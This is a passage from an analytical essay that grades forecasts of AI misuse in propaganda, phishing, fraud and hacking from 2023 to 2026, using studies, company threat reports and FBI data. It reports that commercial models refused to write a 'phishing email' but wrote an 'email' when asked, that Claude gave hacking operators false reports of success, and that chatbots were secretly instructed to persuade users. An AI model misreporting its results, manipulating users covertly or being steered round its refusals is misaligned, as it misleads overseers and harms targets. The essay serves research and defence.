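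The best-known cases in these reviews involved pictures, sound and video. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately wrote only about text, partly because people find machine-written text hard to recognise. A shortage of known deepfakes is therefore only indirect evidence about their forecast.

Proving that a campaign had no effect is also hard. If propaganda moved half a percent of voters, nobody could tell from the election result, because polls often miss by more than that. But there was little sign that older methods had worked well either. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of American Twitter users in late 2017 that found contact with Internet Research Agency accounts had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Using a language model to double the output of a campaign like that might still have little effect.

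Some of the harm was indirect. Stockwell describes voters who could no longer tell whether election material was genuine, and a British candidate who received abuse after people wrongly concluded from an edited-looking profile picture that the candidate did not exist. Stockwell partly blamed exaggerated talk about AI for creating the conditions for such rumours. Goldstein and colleagues had warned that influence operations could damage trust without changing anyone's views, but in this case the damage occurred without an influence operation.

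Deepfakes continued after 2024. By April 2026, before the American midterm elections, most state deepfake laws only required political actors to disclose their use of AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

### The operations that OpenAI banned

OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse of its models in February 2024. By its 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the company had reported more than 40 networks, including propagandists, scammers and hackers. These networks generally added AI to their existing methods instead of designing new operations around it.

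The largest operation that came to light this way still relied heavily on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who used the chatbot to edit progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". These reports suggested that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The operators also ran other AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own equipment, where OpenAI could not see how they were used.

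The same publication contains some of the best evidence for the bottleneck argument. In an operation OpenAI named "Fish Food", some generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI. This was not a controlled experiment, because the posts were not identical, but the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

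Later operations also had trouble finding readers. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says this group also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins to social media accounts. The activity attracted almost no audience, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts*.

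A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August put more effort into appearing respectable. It promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed group of experts whose index of national sovereignty flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts. They copied material for the institute's website, where OpenAI found that 34 of 36 sampled articles came from elsewhere. Typical posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the impact at the lower end of the third category on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. This rating means the operation was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

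OpenAI can catch only people who use its models, and it benefits from showing that it stops propagandists before they do much harm. But others can see view counts and follower numbers, so OpenAI could not easily have understated them. Its reports are good evidence that propagandists in several countries adopted language models and that many still failed to find an audience.

### How persuasive AI can be

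Once someone is willing to talk, a language model can be more persuasive than an expert. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The participants then spent about 14 minutes in a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

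| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after extra coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The group included four world champions, and the debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

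The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. Its average reply was 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Writing quickly and cheaply may do little for a campaign that nobody reads, but it matters a great deal once a conversation has started.

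The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people did with their money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is still impressive for one short conversation, but a propagandist would need to hold such conversations shortly before a vote, with people who are not paid to take part.

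In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used a normal chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

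The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, too small a change to distinguish from chance. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations and the covert campaign 0.034, about a tenth as much.

Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The researchers chose basic income because it relates to everyday subjects like jobs and money, and they added economic news and suggested topics when the chatbot struggled to raise it. Even then, 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject. Assignment to that group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those who received it:

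0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

This figure was about a fifth of the roughly 0.36 expected if lack of opportunity were the whole explanation, so the brief covert arguments must also have been much less persuasive than an open debate. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

The comparison slightly understates the effect of covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had heard the argument weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, the average covert effect was about 0.10. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to the effect fading over time, but most of it remains.

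Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot pushed users harder might persuade more of them, but would also be more likely to lose customers or get caught.

Velez and colleagues studied a company that secretly changes its own chatbot, a slightly different threat from the one people described in 2023. A foreign propagandist with fake accounts starts with even less access to people's attention and trust than such a company does. But the propagandist can raise politics with strangers directly, and a few long conversations might achieve more than months of hints.

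### Grading the forecasts

Goldstein and colleagues made several predictions, which did not all turn out equally well.

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More, and more varied, propagandists | Partly right: influencers and ordinary voters also made misleading AI content in 2024 |
| A larger role for propaganda firms | Unclear |
| Larger campaigns | Right for DC Weekly, though some states still employ hundreds of people |
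| Cheaper versions of existing methods | Right, but Meta saw only small gains |
| Chatbots that persuade people one at a time | Effective in experiments, with little evidence about covert use |
| More convincing messages | DC Weekly's articles were no more persuasive than before, but AI is very persuasive in conversation |
| Propaganda that is harder to discover | Right about copied text, but leaked notes and ChatGPT accounts gave some operations away |

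The paper's most confident prediction, that language models would be useful for influence operations, came true within nine months. It was also the safest prediction, because saving even a few propagandists some time would have made it correct.

Marcus was right that the cost of writing would collapse, but no measurement so far has shown the political consequences he expected. His forecast had no deadline, so it could still come true. Machine-written text did spread widely, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. But a large amount of generated text does not imply a large amount of disinformation, as Stack Overflow's experience should have made clear.

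Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the bottleneck has held up best. It explains why so many operations adopted AI and still had almost no readers. Their test worked less well. Anyone who followed it would have lowered their estimate of the risk in the summer of 2023, just before DC Weekly switched to GPT-3, and the public did not learn about that site until December. Covert operations take time to uncover, so a few months without reports was weak evidence. Still, DC Weekly used OpenAI's model, not LLaMA, so its case does not support the fear that the LLaMA leak itself would cause a wave of disinformation.

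A successful operation may have escaped notice, but some kinds are easier to hide than others. Journalists and social media companies have many chances to find a campaign that reaches millions of people through public posts. Local elections are more vulnerable because, as Stockwell points out, fewer fact-checkers watch them and voters may be more open to persuasion. Private conversations are the hardest to monitor. Velez and colleagues suggest checking a popular chatbot for bias by asking it the same questions repeatedly, but outsiders cannot do that with a stranger who sends someone a friendly message.

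## 2023 to 2026: spam, phishing and fraud

The ability to generate text easily should help fraudsters more than it helped propagandists. Fraudsters can email people directly instead of building an audience first, and they can make a good living from a handful of victims, while a covert political campaign needs thousands of readers.

Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would let criminals tailor messages in bulk, and OpenAI listed spam and phishing among the possible misuses of GPT-2. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues added that a model could handle the first part of a conversation with a victim. These early forecasters expected deceptive messages to become cheaper to produce, better written and more personal. So far, personalization seems to help criminals much more than better writing does.

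### Whether scammers want convincing emails

In the best-known scam email, a stranger in Nigeria offers a share of a fortune in return for help moving it abroad, then asks for a fee in advance. Most people recognise this story at once, so it seems odd that scammers keep using it.

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley offers an economic explanation for the scam's absurd story. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but someone has to answer the replies, and time spent on a person who chats for a week and never pays is wasted. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on people who are likely to pay. Herley accepts that a less outlandish email would get more replies, including more from potential victims. But in a passage quoted in Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian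 scam*, he predicts that it would make less money.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The scammer's profit is

(people who pay × payment) − (replies × cost of handling a reply).

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay $2,000 | 20 | 12 |
| Profit if each reply costs $50 to handle | −$10,000 | $19,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 to handle | $39,000 | $23,900 |

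If each reply costs a scammer $50 to handle, a language model that only made the email more plausible would turn a profit into a loss. If the model also answered the replies, that cost might fall to something like $1, and the plausible email would become the better choice. Herley's argument therefore casts doubt on the value of better writing alone, but it strengthens the forecast by Weidinger and colleagues.

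The argument also applies only to scams that need the scammer's attention after the victim responds. When someone clicks on a link and types a password into a fake login page, software can collect it, so the scammer has no reason to put off sceptical people.

The anthropologist Radu Umbres doubted that scammers chose the Nigerian story for this reason. In *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* (2013), he pointed out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The first scammers may have been Nigerians whose friends and relatives copied a method that worked. Herley's data fit this explanation, since after Nigeria, scam emails most often mentioned its West African neighbours. Umbres also suggested that most of the familiar emails might come from beginners who seldom make money.

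Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, spent months in the internet cafes of Accra, Ghana, in 2004 and 2010 and asked scammers about their work. In Willamette Week's *Hotseat*, she said that most of the scammers she met were young men who posed as women to attract older men abroad. Some had first chatted honestly with foreigners and gained nothing from it. The scammers played on stereotypes of Africans as orphans or victims, and had trouble making themselves understood by Westerners.

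Burrell was not replying to Herley, and romance scams work differently from letters about a hidden fortune. Still, the men she describes wanted people to believe them, and their clumsy messages look more like a handicap than a strategy. Fluent English would help scammers like these. Neither Herley nor his critics could test what scammers would do if good writing became almost free, as it did after 2022.

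### How much spam AI writes

Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda made the first large measurement of how much malicious email language models write (Hao, Tran et al., 2025, *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*). They analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that by the end of that period language models had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment.

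Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email. But almost no one used a language model to write email before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nearly everything a detector flags in older mail is a false alarm. The researchers used those emails to measure how often their detectors were wrong about human writing. If a detector flags a share a of the old emails and a share f of the new ones, the share written by a model is at least

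(f − a)/(1 − a).

If a detector flags 1% of the old emails and 51.5% of the new ones, then a model wrote at least (0.515 − 0.01)/0.99, or 51%, of the new emails. The true share is higher if the detector misses some machine-written emails, as detectors generally do.

This method is much better than trusting a detector's advertised accuracy, but it assumes that human spam still looks the way it did in 2022. If people have started to write more like chatbots, or spammers have moved to subjects that confuse the detector, the false-alarm rate may have risen. Such a change would have to be enormous to explain a rise to half of all spam, and all three detectors the researchers tried showed steady growth. The data also omit emails that Barracuda failed to catch, which may be machine-written more often than the spam it caught if AI helps spam get past filters.

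The 51% figure is the share of spam that is AI-generated, and that share can rise without people receiving more spam. This happens, for example, when a spammer replaces a million hand-written emails a day with a million generated ones.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-generated emails were more formal, with more sophisticated language and fewer grammatical errors. Some were reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda thinks that attackers test different wordings, as advertisers do, to see which ones get past filters and attract clicks. The existence of variants doesn't establish this, since a spammer might also vary the wording just to avoid sending thousands of identical messages.

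The researchers found no significant difference in urgency between AI-generated and human-written emails. Wei Hao, the Columbia student who led the study, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers mainly used AI to evade spam filters and correct their mistakes. The attackers had kept their old methods, much like the propagandists that OpenAI banned.

Many spammers evidently want to write better, which is evidence against the idea that bad writing is usually deliberate. It is weaker evidence against Herley's argument, which is about far-fetched stories, because a model can correct every error in a letter about a Nigerian fortune without making the story more believable.

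Fraudsters have been slower to adopt AI for business email compromise. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the study, said in comments published by Channel Insider that this is because these attacks must be tailored more carefully to the victim's circumstances. A fraudster who wants a finance director to transfer money must know who normally asks for transfers and how. Writing the email may take only a few minutes, so a model that only writes saves little work. AI could save more as agents take over the research.

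Spammers have also used models outside email. In April 2025, the security company SentinelOne described AkiraBot, a program that advertised dubious search-engine services through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. It sent a description of each site to an OpenAI model, which wrote a message tailored to that business. The messages were harder to filter because their text could vary from site to site. AkiraBot posted to about 80,000 websites, and OpenAI disabled the account key it used.

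AkiraBot automated spam on a large scale and tailored each message, much as OpenAI feared in 2019. But it was mostly a nuisance, and it was closer to the misuse OpenAI found on its own service in 2022, when customers were using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products, than to the political manipulation that got most of the attention.

### Experiments with phishing emails

Because spam counts don't measure whether AI makes deception more successful, researchers have sent phishing emails to volunteers, students and employees and recorded who clicked.

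The earliest work on spear phishing with language models generated emails but did not send them. For *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), Hazell had a model write personal emails to more than 600 British members of parliament, using facts from Wikipedia. Each email cost less than a cent to generate. This showed that personal emails had become cheap to produce, but the study did not test whether anyone would fall for them.

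In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues tested less personal emails on 112 people. Between 30% and 44% clicked on links in emails written by GPT, compared with 19% to 28% for ordinary phishing emails. Emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of expert principles, had click rates of 69% to 79%. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a much larger trial at a university, with emails that seemed to come from inside the university. Emails written by people and by the model got similar results overall, although the model's emails did significantly better in one of the three scenarios.

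Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) then tried to automate the whole process in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. Their tool searched the web for each target, compiled a profile, and wrote and sent an email. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who thought they had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails.

| Type of email | Share of people who clicked |
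|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, then checked by a person | 56% |

The tool found accurate and sufficient information about 88% of its targets. Its emails cost about four cents each. The same research and writing took about 34 minutes per target by hand. Human checking added almost nothing, because the researchers judged that 71% of the emails needed no changes, up from 25% in their 2023 study.

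Each group had about 25 people, so these percentages are imprecise. A result of 54%, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 70%. The participants had also told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked, which made them easier to find and to interest than strangers would be.

Another problem with the comparison with experts is that their emails were only partly personalised, inviting people to join a project that covered many research fields. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting error also changed how the link appeared. Oddly, 72% of the people who got those 11 emails clicked, accounting for about 8 of the 13 clicks on expert emails. The 13 emails without the error got about 5 clicks, or 38%. The automated emails may therefore have been better than the ones the experts intended to send, but with so few people this is little more than a guess.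 The study is good evidence that automated spear phishing can work very well on people who expect relevant emails from strangers, but weak evidence about how AI compares with the best human fraudsters.

The commercial models mostly refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email". A convincing invitation can look the same whether a university or a criminal sends it, so a developer cannot easily block the criminal's request without blocking the university's, a problem that also arose with essays.

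Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a far larger trial with about 7,700 recipients at one university. They started with only email addresses. A program searched for each address, and small open-weight models picked out the relevant facts, wrote a profile and composed an email.

The researchers compared these emails with a generic email written by a person, a generic email written by a model, and 100 personal emails that people wrote by hand. The table applies their click rates to a campaign with 10,000 recipients.

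| Type of email | Click rate | Clicks from 10,000 recipients | Cost of writing the emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 4.1% | 410 | Very little, for one text |
| Generic, by a model | 3.7% | 370 | Very little, for one text |
| Personal, by a model | 10.0% | 1,000 | About $300 |
| Personal, by a person | 24.2% | 2,420 | About 1,200 hours of work |

(The 10.0% is the share of emails sent, whereas the other rates are shares of emails delivered. Measured the same way as the others, it would be 10.4%.)

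The model's generic email did no better than the human one, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. However, the human email was competently written, so the result does not rule out that a model would help a scammer who writes poor English.

The handwritten personal emails were by far the most effective, but few criminals would have time to write many of them. Someone who spent a 40-hour week on them at the researchers' pace would finish about 330 and get around 80 clicks. For $300, the automated system could get 1,000 clicks from 10,000 people. Brundage and colleagues predicted this combination of scale and effectiveness in 2018.

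Czybik and colleagues conclude that automated personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. All the automated personal emails went to people with some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any, who clicked only 3% to 4% of the time. Among people with public information, the click rate was 5.6% to 7.6% for the model's generic email, depending on how much information there was, and 6.3% to 12.7% for the personal emails. Personalisation therefore raised the click rate in this group by up to about 70%, but the estimate is rough because few of these people received the generic email.

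Even that smaller gain would be worth paying for. If personalisation raised the click rate from 7% to 10%, a campaign of 10,000 emails would get about 300 extra clicks for $300, or about $1 each.

Personalisation helped least with the people who had the most information online. Their click rate was 6.3%, compared with more than 12% for those with a low or medium amount. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased it more and kept fewer specific details, so the emails became vaguer. Better models might not have this weakness. The largest model in the system had 14 billion parameters, and criminals in 2026 have access to much more capable systems.

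The university had also reminded its staff about phishing a week before the first emails arrived, which should have made them more careful. But the researchers arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter. This may not have affected the result much, because when they tested the university's commercial filter on the attacks, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. A real campaign might do worse if its sender addresses or websites had a bad reputation.

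A click on a phishing link also does not always lead to a theft. The victim may close the page, the bank may stop the payment, or a stolen password may be useless without a code from the victim's phone. A trial that reports a 10% click rate therefore cannot be used to predict how much money people will lose.

The same models can help defenders. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether emails were suspicious, and it identified 97% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. That is too few legitimate emails to show that such a filter would be practical. A filter that wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate emails would be impractical for an office, but it would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

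### What victims lost

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports from victims of online crime in the United States. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to give separate figures for AI. Of just over a million complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, and those victims lost $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
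|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |

Most of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud. The FBI says criminals use fake videos of celebrities and executives to promote investments, and use chatbots to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. The second method closely matches what Weidinger and colleagues described, but the FBI does not say how many victims talked to a chatbot.

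The 4% figure probably understates how much fraud involves AI. Victims can mention AI only if they notice it, and a well-written email gives them little reason to suspect it. The FBI concludes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. Hao and colleagues attributed at least 14% of business email compromise emails to a model by April 2025, yet only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about this crime in 2025, or 0.5%, mentioned AI. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because most fraudulent emails fail and never lead to a complaint. Still, it would be surprising if AI were used in 14% of the emails but only 0.5% of the successful frauds.

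AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out that many victims also never report the crime. That makes the dollar amount too low, but it would affect the percentage only if victims of AI fraud were more or less likely to report it than other victims.

The figure may also be too high, because the FBI's label means only that a complaint mentions AI. Someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading system" would count, even if the criminals never used a language model. A victim may also blame AI for a fraud that a person carried out unaided. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the amount "a floor, not a ceiling", but that would be true only if all these complaints involved AI.

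Even if every label were correct, the total would not measure marginal risk, because it includes frauds that would have succeeded without AI. According to the FBI, organised gangs in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficked people to do the work. These gangs could hold long conversations with the people they defrauded before language models existed.

Total reported losses grew more slowly after ChatGPT's release than in the two years before it. They grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before criminals could have used it much, then by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. The pandemic and the popularity of cryptocurrency, among other factors, also affected these numbers, and AI may have kept growth higher than it would otherwise have been. But the faster growth before ChatGPT makes it harder to attribute the recent increase mainly to AI.

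The FBI also reported more than $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted in 2018 that AI would imitate voices convincingly, but the reported losses from these scams are far smaller than those from investment fraud.

### Claims by security companies

Security companies have published much more dramatic numbers. The most famous is a 1,265% rise in phishing emails, which SlashNext reported in October 2023 and the press linked to ChatGPT. Many works cite it, including *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper about using language models to waste scammers' time.

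A rise of 1,265% means nearly 14 times as many emails. SlashNext counted malicious phishing emails without showing that AI had written them. The rise came after ChatGPT's release, but other changes in that period could also explain it, such as a few very large campaigns or better detection by the company. SlashNext also sells protection against phishing, which gives it a reason to choose the most alarming comparison. Losses reported to the FBI grew by only 21% in 2023, so even if the count was accurate, the extra emails cannot have been nearly as profitable as the old ones.

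Barracuda also sells email security, so it has the same incentive to exaggerate the threat. Its figures deserve more trust because it worked with university researchers, checked the detectors against older emails, and published a much lower number for business email compromise than for spam. A company that only wanted to frighten its customers would have had little reason to emphasise that people were still behind most business email compromise, the most expensive threat it reported on.

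### How long the forecasts took to come true

OpenAI warned about automated spam in February 2019. That year, its staff found people discussing the idea online but found no code for it. The measured share of spam written by AI began to rise only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly four years after the warning, and passed half in spring 2025.

Hao and colleagues' method could not have detected a small amount of AI spam before ChatGPT, because they assumed there was none and would have counted any they found as false alarms. There must have been some, since OpenAI had already caught customers using GPT-3 for spam. But if models had written a large share of spam in early 2022, the detectors would have flagged a large share of the emails from that period. The delay was therefore real, although it is uncertain exactly when AI spam began.

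GPT-2 was probably good enough to produce some kinds of spam in 2019, but a spammer would have had to set it up, discard its nonsensical output and improve on templates that already worked. ChatGPT and its successors removed most of that effort, and using them to reword messages immediately helped spammers get past filters. OpenAI had correctly predicted this misuse but had little idea when it would become worthwhile.

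The forecasts about targeted fraud are harder to judge. Researchers have shown that a model can write personal emails for a few cents and that people click on them, but nobody has shown that spear phishing makes up a larger share of phishing now than it did in 2018. In the Barracuda data, AI spread much faster through bulk spam than through business email compromise, although Brundage and colleagues had expected automation to save the most work on targeted messages.

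## 2024 to 2026: malware and computer intrusion

Criminals often use phishing to get into an organisation's network, where they can steal data or install ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Researchers warned early on that AI would help with both the phishing emails and the break-in itself. The warning about break-ins looked for years like one of their least accurate predictions, but it largely came true in autumn 2026.

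### The 2018 forecast and the case against it

Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would speed up the search for flaws in software, help hackers choose targets and avoid detection, and let an attack adapt when defenders responded. They thought AI tools could do much better than the simple programs that had long exploited known flaws automatically, and might eventually outperform human hackers, though perhaps not for some time.

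Their report looked about five years ahead, and by early 2023 there was little sign of such attacks outside research and competitions. Sceptics argued that a lack of technical skill was not what held criminals back, a good explanation similar to the one Narayanan and Kapoor gave for propaganda. Criminals who couldn't write malware (harmful software) could rent it, and many break-ins required only a stolen password or a program that nobody had updated, so a chatbot that wrote mediocre malware would add little.

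Breaking into a network takes time as well as skill. An attacker has to examine the target's systems, try things that mostly fail and decide what to do next. A criminal who knows how to rob a small charity might still not think it worth a week's work. The 2018 forecast by Brundage and colleagues depended partly on the price of this labour, because they expected cheaper attacks to make more victims worth the effort.

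### Two official forecasts

Forecasts by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, are easier to grade because they use a fixed set of terms for probability. *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* gives the approximate range for each term.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
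| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Events that the NCSC calls "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten. If "unlikely" counts as 30%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't. "Realistic possibility" means that the event will probably not happen, even though the phrase sounds like a warning.

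The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It also predicted that AI would almost certainly make phishing and reconnaissance (research on a target) more effective and harder to detect.

The NCSC expected AI to help less with the technical work. It judged that AI was likely to help attackers write malware and find vulnerabilities (flaws that let an intruder in), but only by making existing techniques more efficient. In the near term, this help was highly likely to benefit only attackers who were already capable. More advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had collected enough malware to train a model to write new malware that could evade security filters.

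The NCSC also rated how much AI would help different attackers. It expected novices to get a lot of help with phishing, a moderate amount with malware, and none with moving through a network once they were inside. It expected organised criminals to get only minimal help with malware. These ratings are hard to check because the NCSC did not say how large a "moderate uplift" is.

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* focused much more on vulnerabilities. The agency considered it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find and exploit them. It said that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed available fixes, and was highly likely to help skilled attackers find zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no fix yet. The agency considered fully automated advanced attacks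 unlikely by 2027 because skilled people would still need to be involved.

The NCSC added that "Technical surprise is likely", which means a 55% to 75% chance on the agency's own scale. This was sensible advice, but it also gave the agency an excuse if its other forecasts failed.

### Intrusions run partly by agents in 2025

Company reports initially supported the view that AI mostly made existing work more efficient. The hackers that OpenAI banned had generally added its models to methods they already used.

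In August 2025, three months after the second NCSC assessment, Claude's developer, Anthropic, reported a more serious case, in which one criminal had used its programming agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic thought this would normally have taken a team. Its threat report also described a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write the software without Claude. This was evidence against the 2024 forecast that only capable attackers would get technical help, although that forecast applied only to the "near term" and may have been right for its first year.

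In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. According to Anthropic, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude's output also included false reports of success, so the operators had to check it.

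Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account. A percentage of "work" is also hard to interpret, because the few decisions people made may have mattered more than hundreds of routine steps. Still, Anthropic could see how the attackers used its model, which outside investigators usually can't. It also had little to gain from revealing that its product had helped spies, except perhaps a reputation for candour and powerful models.

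### The wave of autumn 2026

Serious attacks on Britain did not rise steadily before the autumn. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to 31 August 2026, after counting 89 and then 204 in its two previous annual reviews. In 88% of incidents at large organisations, the attackers got in by one of four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

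In June 2026, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years. Software companies then released fixes at record rates, but by 22 September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of known vulnerabilities, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

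Three weeks later, NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The rise had apparently begun before Horne predicted one. Break-ins take time to notice and investigate, so even a national agency may not recognise a trend until weeks after it starts.

Other countries reported similar problems. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. That was roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) says the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure (essential services such as electricity and water) around the world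 since at least October.

Companies that help victims recover from breaches ran short of staff. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) describes how one of them, Sygnia, reached its limit on 29 October, when another client reported a breach. Reuters surveyed 16 security companies, which said breaches had risen by 30% to 100%. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, opens by saying that breaches have doubled, but a doubling is the highest increase in the Reuters survey.

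### Why attacks rose without new methods

The NCSC officials said that none of the weaknesses were new, but that attackers were using agents to exploit them faster, more persistently and at low cost. They added that the agents' tools gave attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

This supports the sceptics' point that criminals did not lack skill. But the sceptics were wrong to infer that AI would make little difference, because it could also do much of the time-consuming work. In 2023, a chatbot could answer a hacker's question, but a person had to act on the answer, see what happened and ask again. An agent can choose a step, use other software to carry it out, and choose the next step from the result, all on its own. As models became able to complete longer tasks, people could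 hand over more of the work.

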